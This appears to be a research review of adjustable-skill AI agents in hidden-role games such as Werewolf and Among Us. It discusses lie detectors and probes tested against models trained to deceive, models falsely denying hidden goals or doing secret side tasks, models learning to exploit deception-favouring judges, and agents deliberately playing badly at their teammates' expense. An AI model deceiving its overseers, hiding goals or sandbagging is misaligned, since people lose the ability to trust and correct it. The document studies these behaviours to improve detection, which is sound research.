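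*Did you lie?* (2026) reports that lie detectors did better on more capable models but much worse on models that researchers had trained to behave deceptively. For three detectors, median accuracy fell from between 0.81 and 0.85 to between 0.50 and 0.65, where 0.50 is chance. Two of the three also did badly on models that were only instructed to deceive in one of the same ways, so the kind of deception may matter more than the training.

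This complicates the use of a trained agent like DVM. If a detector does worse on it than on an ordinary model, the cause could be better lies, an unfamiliar kind of lie, or a side effect of training. Testing the same trained agent at every strength removes part of this problem because the training stays the same.

*AVCORP* (Saad, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to an adjustable setting for lying skill. It is a collection of discussions that language models wrote for 250 games of Avalon, with each evil player assigned one of three skill levels. The weakest liars contradict themselves, the middle ones occasionally slip, and the best are subtle and plan ahead. The program fixed the result of every quest before the models wrote the dialogue, so a player's skill at lying could not affect who won.

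Saad and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to find the evil players. The best version named both of them in 18 of 25 new games. Claude Opus 5.5 also named both in 18 games, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 16. The collection includes each evil player's skill level, so researchers could use it to plot a catch rate for each level.

That plot would need careful interpretation. The skill levels come from instructions, and a language model checked that the dialogue matched them, but that check does not measure how many listeners each liar fools. The levels also differ in tactics. The best liars use only tactics for attacking others or exploiting a situation, while the weaker ones can also use defensive tactics such as vague filler. A detector might therefore do better at one level simply because it recognises the tactics used there.

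### Winning and lying well

A werewolf can win because its partner plays well, the villagers panic, or it chooses its victims cleverly. If these matter more than its lies, its win rate is a poor measure of how well it deceives.

In *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems*, Mirakhor (2026) measured how well models detected and carried out deception in more than 8,700 games of Among Us by asking players what they believed at fixed points in each meeting. Models with higher ratings as crewmates were better at identifying impostors, with a correlation of 0.81. For impostors, the correlation between rating and skill at deceiving was only 0.22, compared with 0.47 between rating and survival.

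With about 20 models, a correlation of 0.22 is compatible with anything from a slight negative relationship to a fairly strong positive one of 0.6, so deception may still matter for winning. Mirakhor's results do show that Deception Elo, or any other rating based on wins, needs checking against a direct measure of deception before anyone uses it to rank liars.

Milkowski and Weninger also found little connection between deception and winning in 1,100 text games of Among Us. Their agents rarely told outright lies. They mostly equivocated, giving vague or hedged answers that would be hard to disprove, and did so more when other players pressured them. Every agent used the same model, Llama 3.2, so the study shows little about whether a much better liar would win more often.

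In *Lies We Can See*, Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a three-dimensional version of Among Us in Minecraft, where impostors can deceive through actions as well as speech, for example by pretending to do tasks or following a victim before attacking. The clearest difference between winning and losing models was how well they imitated ordinary crewmates' movements, though some of the top models relied more on false statements. A detector that read only what was said in meetings would miss much of what made the models that relied on imitation successful.

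DVM has a similar problem, since its target win rate barely affects its speech. A detector that reads speech might catch a werewolf with a 20% target as often as one with a 60% target, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the detector works equally well against better liars.

It would be better to grade the lies directly. A fixed panel of listener models could rate the werewolf's suspiciousness before and after each speech, and the average drop would measure how persuasive the speeches are. The panel must not include the detector, or the two axes of the graph would partly measure the same thing.

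The designer would also need a way to adjust the speeches, such as the search in *MultiMind*. Plotting the catch rate against the panel's measure would then show how detection changes as lies become more convincing, regardless of the win rate.

Mini-Mafia might be a better place to start than nine-player Werewolf. It has one liar, one accuser and one undecided listener, and a single vote decides the game, so its win rate is much closer to a measure of lying skill than Werewolf's is.

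### Lies outside the game

Some evidence suggests that detectors can work both inside and outside games. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso trained probes on factual questions, having told the model to pretend to be honest or dishonest. The probes detected deception in Among Us with an AUROC above 0.95. But the deceptive examples came mostly from impostors and the honest ones from crewmates, so the probes may have been detecting the player's role rather than individual lies. Almost all of these tests used one model, Phi-4, so they don't show how well the probes work as the liar improves.

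Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained probes on 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, including games of Among Us played with Golechha and Garriga-Alonso's program. The probes worked well on quite different tasks. In one, agents did an ordinary job while secretly working on a second task the user had not requested, and the best probe identified the secret work with an AUROC of 0.987. In another, a probe caught 94% of a model's false denials that it had a hidden goal and wrongly flagged 3% of its honest denials.

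These results don't show how much the game data helped. Hollinsworth and colleagues limited each source to 8,000 transcripts, so Among Us transcripts make up less than 5% of the total. Retraining the probes without them would show whether they make any difference.

The probes also target only statements the model believes to be false. A werewolf who says "I'm not sure about player 3" may mislead the other players without saying anything false. The agents in Milkowski and Weninger's games mostly deceived this way, so even a perfect detector of false statements might miss most of their deception.

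Saad and colleagues' detectors did not transfer easily even to the same game with human players. In 20 human games of Avalon, the trained versions named the exact set of evil players 20% to 47% of the time. The untrained model did so 40% of the time with one prompt and 20% with another. Training did improve a score that gave partial credit in every round. Saad and colleagues have not tested their detectors on deception outside Avalon.

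The shape of a detector's curve may transfer to other tasks better than its exact values. If detector A's catch rate falls 10 points between weak and strong werewolves and detector B's falls 55, A may also be the safer choice on another task, even if both have different catch rates there. Researchers could check this by testing both detectors on a second task with weak and strong liars, such as a negotiation in which one side conceals a fact.

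### Whether to train a better liar

An adjustable agent can't be set above its maximum skill, so to test a detector against better liars than current models, researchers would have to train a model to be more persuasive. Zhang and colleagues' vote-steering experiment showed that this is possible on a small scale. Training raised the win rate of DeepSeek-7B's side by 48%, though the gain for Qwen3-4B was only 4%.

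Zhang and colleagues call social influence a dual-use ability because an agent that can unite a team around a good plan might also exploit people's biases or mislead them. They suggest that training for influence may need limits based on truthfulness, consent, freedom of choice, and openness about uncertainty. Consent is easy to arrange in Werewolf because everyone has agreed to a game with lying, but requiring the werewolf to be truthful would make it useless for the experiment.

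The best argument for training agents to lie in a game is that their lies are easy to study there. The program records the truth, the lies need not harm anyone outside the game, and researchers can find a detector's weak points before they rely on it. If models will become more persuasive anyway, it is useful to know how well detectors will work against them.

The main argument against training a model to deceive in the game is that it may also deceive elsewhere. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* notes that when a model learns from a judge that usually prefers deceptive answers, it can learn to exploit the judge, and more of its deception then goes undetected. Rewarding a werewolf for fooling gullible villagers creates a similar incentive. Anyone who obtained the model could also train it further for fraud or propaganda.

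Both arguments depend on how well skill at lying transfers from the game to other settings. A model that learns to lie in Werewolf but becomes no better at lying elsewhere is fairly harmless, though researchers may learn little from it about detecting other lies. More transfer makes the tests more useful and the model more dangerous. Researchers can reduce the danger and still share their results by publishing the detector's accuracy at each skill level and keeping the model private.

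Publishing examples of lies carries a smaller risk. Saad and colleagues released their Avalon dialogue because safety researchers need to see what a detector must catch, even though a model could learn to imitate the deceptive lines. They published reasoning only from the investigator's side, so it includes no plans for deceiving people.

Researchers could run much of the experiment without training a more persuasive model. They could start with a current model at full strength and make its speeches less convincing in steps. If the catch rate barely changes near the top of this range, there is little immediate reason to build a better liar. If it is still falling steeply there, the case for training one is stronger, because the detector may fail just above current models' skill level. Extrapolating the catch rate to more skilled liars would be risky, because Costa and Vicente's formula was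 least accurate for the most successful liars.

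## Fairness to players and between models

None of DVM's experiments measures fairness, although Zhang and colleagues write that controlling an agent's skill gives insight into it. An adjustable agent could be unfair by giving opponents wins they didn't earn, making its teammates lose by not trying, or picking on some players because of their names or seats. Each kind of unfairness needs different evidence, and nobody appears to have collected any for an adjustable agent in a hidden-role game.

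### Closer games

The usual argument for adjusting an opponent is that a very strong one discourages learners and a very weak one teaches them little, as *Minibal* notes. Players of other games seem to like adaptation. In *Colwell's Castle Defence* (2018), adding it raised average enjoyment from 5.8 to 8 out of 10 among weaker players and from 5.9 to 8.3 among stronger players, even though the stronger players found the game harder and got less far. *Personalized Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment* (2024) cites an earlier experiment in which players enjoyed games more when the opponent adapted to them.

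In *Enhancing Player Enjoyment with a Two-Tier DRL and LLM-Based Agent System*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a set of opponents for the fighting game Street Fighter II, including some clumsy ones for beginners. A language model used the player's record and comments to choose each opponent. Six people played five matches against opponents chosen this way and five against random opponents from the same set. They rated the chosen opponents higher on average for enjoyment and suitable difficulty. With only six people, Wang and colleagues ran no significance tests. The language model also chose between fighting styles, so better-matched strength may not explain the higher ratings.

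In *Hierarchical Control in Multi-Agent Games*, Hösch, Sestini and colleagues (2026) had 15 people play a two-against-two shooting game against three kinds of fixed-strength opponent, with 90 rounds against each. People most enjoyed playing against a language model directing trained fighters, which also won most often, at 25.6% of its rounds. But a preference for closer games doesn't explain the other results. An opponent with hand-written rules won 13.3% and got the lowest ratings on every scale, while a single trained network won only 1.1% yet tied for the highest rating on challenge. How an opponent plays may therefore matter more to people than how often it wins.

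The effect of winning more often can also be mistaken for a benefit of adaptation. In *Continuous Reinforcement Learning-based Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment in a Visual Working Memory Game* (2023), 52 people tried three ways of adapting the difficulty, for 20 trials each. They felt most competent with the method that used reinforcement learning, but they also won more often with it.

A better test would use one werewolf agent with the same style of speech throughout. Half the learners would practise against it at a fixed strength, and the other half would practise while it adapted its strength to them. Everyone would then play the same fixed opponent, so that the final games measured what they had learned.

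### Wins that skill does not change

The argument against adaptation is that it can make skill worthless. By the Elo formula, a player rated 1600 beats a fixed opponent rated 1400 about 76% of the time, and a player rated 1200 about 24% of the time. If the opponent adapts until everyone wins half their games, the stronger player wins no more often than the weaker one, and a player who practises enough to rise from 1200 to 1600 gets no better results.

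A designer could compromise by moving the opponent only halfway towards the player's rating:

| Opponent | Win rate of a 1600 player | Win rate of a 1200 player |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 1400 | 76% | 24% |
| Moves halfway to the player's rating | 64% | 36% |
| Matches the player's rating | 50% | 50% |

Full matching also gives players a reason to lose on purpose. Someone could throw a few unimportant games, get a weaker opponent, and then beat it when the result counts.

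Showing people the opponent's rating would solve part of the problem, because better players could then see that they face stronger opponents, even if they don't win more often. With the rating hidden, players may misjudge their own ability. *Evenly Matched Competition Strategies* describes a 2009 system that gave weaker and stronger students an equal chance of doing well. The weaker students came to see their performance much as the stronger ones saw theirs. That is encouraging in a classroom, but it could mislead someone deciding whether they are ready for a tournament.

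*Assistance in Games* (Lusty, 2026), a student dissertation, compared versions of a platform game with no help, hidden help and visible help. Hidden help improved players' experience and their opinion of their own skill. That opinion may not have been accurate, which matters more when players want a practice partner than when they want entertainment.

Telling players that a game adapts to them does not necessarily spoil the fun. Players of two other digital games felt more immersed when told this, whether or not it was true. Tampere University's *What is fairness, really?* points out that removing some of the stronger player's pieces in chess makes the contest unequal but can make it feel fairer. Both players can see that handicap, but a villager cannot see that a werewolf is holding back.

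No study appears to have measured how Werewolf players react to learning afterwards that an opponent held back. *How Can Assistance and Its Disclosure Promote Fairness in Inclusive Esports?* has a design that researchers could adapt. Nine people, four of them with upper limb disabilities, played one-on-one shooting matches under four conditions, which varied whether there was aim assistance and whether this was disclosed. For Werewolf, researchers could replace aim assistance with a weakened werewolf and ask players how fair each game was. They should also ask whether players would play again, since some people may accept a handicap in a practice game but resent it in a ranked one.

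### Teammates share the losses

An agent in Werewolf wins or loses with its team, so lowering its win rate also lowers its teammates'. Suppose a village of four people and one agent wins 50 games in 100 when everyone tries to win. If the agent has a target win rate of 30% and reaches it, the four people also win only 30 games in 100, 20 fewer than with a teammate who was trying.

The agent may also have to play very badly to reach its target, because it has only one vote in five. Suppose its choices decide the result in 25 of the 100 games, and the village wins all 25 if the agent plays well. To bring the village down from 50 wins to 30, the agent has to lose 20 of those 25 games. If its choices decide only 15 games, the village will win at least 35 and the agent can't reach its target.

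DVM's control test did not measure this harm. DVM controlled the whole village, so every member had the same target and no teammate was trying to win.

Players agree to let the werewolves lie to them, but villagers don't expect a teammate to argue for a vote it has reason to think is wrong. DVM's Discussor could do this whenever the Decider chooses a bad vote.

A teammate can also mislead a model. In *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed 40 versions of open models the same 1,224 accusations and expressions of suspicion from Werewolf games. Acting as a villager, each model rated how its suspicions changed on a scale from −3 to +3. When a model already trusted the accuser, its suspicion of the accused rose by an average of 0.94 if the accuser was a villager and 0.96 if the accuser was a werewolf. A trusted villager who accuses the wrong person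 on purpose would probably be just as persuasive.

People and models already play on the same side. *Persuasive and Compliant Tendencies Predict Group Decision-Making in Humans and Language Models* (2026) includes a game in which a person and a DeepSeek model were werewolves together. A weak partner would probably hurt a pair of werewolves more than a village of five, because it makes up half the team.

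The simplest way to protect people from having a weakened teammate is to use weakened agents only as their opponents. If the teams have to be mixed, the designer could put an equally weak agent on each side, or tell everyone the agent's skill target and leave the games unranked. Large harms take relatively few games to detect. By the earlier formula, about 90 games with the agent at full strength and 90 at the low target would usually be enough to detect a fall from 50% to 30% in its teammates' win rate.

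### Whether a low target changes who gets the blame

A player's name is unrelated to their role, so voting by name wastes votes that could have removed a werewolf. Training an agent to win as often as possible should discourage voting this way. A low target win rate removes much of that pressure, because the agent has to make some bad votes anyway. Suppose one agent spreads its bad votes across all the innocent players and another aims them all at the player named Diana. If the decision chains record only the roles of the people the agent votes against, DVM's reward is the same for both agents.

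Xu and colleagues found that the training that made their werewolf stronger also reduced its habit of killing player 0, which is some evidence that bias and strength can change together. They did not test whether weakening the trained agent would bring the habit back.

*Ethical Considerations of Large Language Models in Game Playing* (2025), by Zhang, Li and colleagues, a different group from DVM's, reports a test for gender bias in 96 seven-player games played by the model GLM-3. The researchers replayed decisions after changing only the gender labels. When they reversed the other players' genders, the seer kept the same night target 63.5% of the time and the guard 35.3%. Werewolves killed female players more often, and guards protected male players more often. In another 70 games, the researchers used first names such as Kenneth and Judith instead of labels. Adding the names changed more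 than half the votes in every role.

Some of those decisions would probably have changed anyway, since a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. The study describes no repeat runs with unchanged prompts. Li and colleagues included such runs when testing whether wording affects how agents treat a speaker. They replayed saved days of Werewolf with DeepSeek, and 14% to 16% of votes changed even when the text stayed the same. Simpler or more elaborate language made no measurable difference to trust, and its effects on votes were not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. GLM-3's answers may vary more or less than DeepSeek's, so the 14% to 16% can't simply be subtracted from the gender results.

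A difference in results between two names does not necessarily show gender bias. In Costa and Vicente's Mini-Mafia games, the two-point gap between Bob and Diana is about three times its standard error, but male names as a group did only 0.4 points better than female names, which could easily be chance.

None of these studies of names, gender or wording varies the agent's skill. Yang's study comes closest, because it compares models of different sizes. When a werewolf whom the observer already distrusted accused someone, suspicion of the accused rose by 0.30 in the smallest models and fell by 0.12 in the largest. Ability can therefore affect how a model reacts to an accusation. But the study compared different models rather than one model at different settings, and it did not vary the players' names.

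A direct test would reuse the same game records at every setting:

1. Save several hundred games just before a speech or vote.
2. Make copies in which two players swap names, identity descriptions or seat numbers, and nothing else changes.
3. Run one agent on every copy at a low target and a high one, with repeat runs on the unchanged records.
4. Count how often the agent accuses or votes against the same player under each name, and compare the gap at the two targets.

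The last step needs the most data. Suppose the agent votes against a player 12.5% of the time under one name and 17.5% under another at the low target, with no such gap at the high target. Detecting the gap at the low target takes about 800 votes under each name. Showing that the gap is smaller at the high target takes about 1,500 votes for each name at each target, though comparing copies of the same record should reduce this. Replays are fairly cheap; Li and colleagues ran 4,335 for about $195.

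The analysis also has to allow for differences in how often an agent would vote for a player before the name has any effect. Costa and Vicente treat a name's effect as a fixed addition to the log odds. On that scale, a bias that raises a 50% chance to 55% would raise a 20% chance only to about 23%. An agent could therefore seem less biased at one setting just because it was already less likely to vote for the player there.

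For DVM, seat numbers may matter more than names, because the Decider takes encoded events as input, and these probably don't include names. Names could still affect the Predictor's guesses and the Discussor's speeches, but a change in bias between settings would have to start with the Decider, because only the Decider receives the target.

### Comparing models that win equally often

Adjustable agents could also make comparisons between models fairer. Suppose model A wins 60% of its games as a werewolf and model B wins 40%. If A tells more lies per game, that may be because it survives longer and speaks more often. Setting A's target win rate to 40% removes the difference in win rate, but the comparison then depends on how the designer weakened A.

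In this invented example, B tells three lies per game:

| Version of model A | Win rate | Lies per game |
|---|---|---|
| Full strength | 60% | 4 |
| Weakened through worse night kills | 40% | 4 |
| Weakened through less deceptive speeches | 40% | 2 |

One weakened version of A seems less honest than B and the other seems more honest, although both win exactly as often as B. Lying also helps werewolves win, so a model that rarely lies has to play better in other ways to reach 40%. Matching on win rate can therefore remove part of the difference the researcher wants to measure.

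In Costa and Vicente's formula, different abilities can produce the same win rate. The mafioso wins 62% of games with a one-point advantage over the detective if the villager's responsiveness is 0.5, or with a quarter-point advantage if the responsiveness is 2. Two models that each play all three roles could therefore have identical win rates and very different skill at lying.

Researchers should publish measures of how the models play alongside the matched win rate. *SocialGym* (2026) reports how often each model votes for a living werewolf when on the village side, compared with random voting, and how often its werewolves vote against their own partner. A similar measure for honesty would be the share of a model's statements that are false, calculated separately for each role. Also comparing the models at full strength would show whether a difference appeared only after one was weakened.

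Researchers can study many questions about honesty or bias without matching win rates. They can give two models the same saved game moments and compare what the models say and how they vote, so that neither model gets more chances to lie by surviving longer. Matching win rates is still useful for studying behaviour that develops over a whole game, such as whether a werewolf keeps up a false story for three days.
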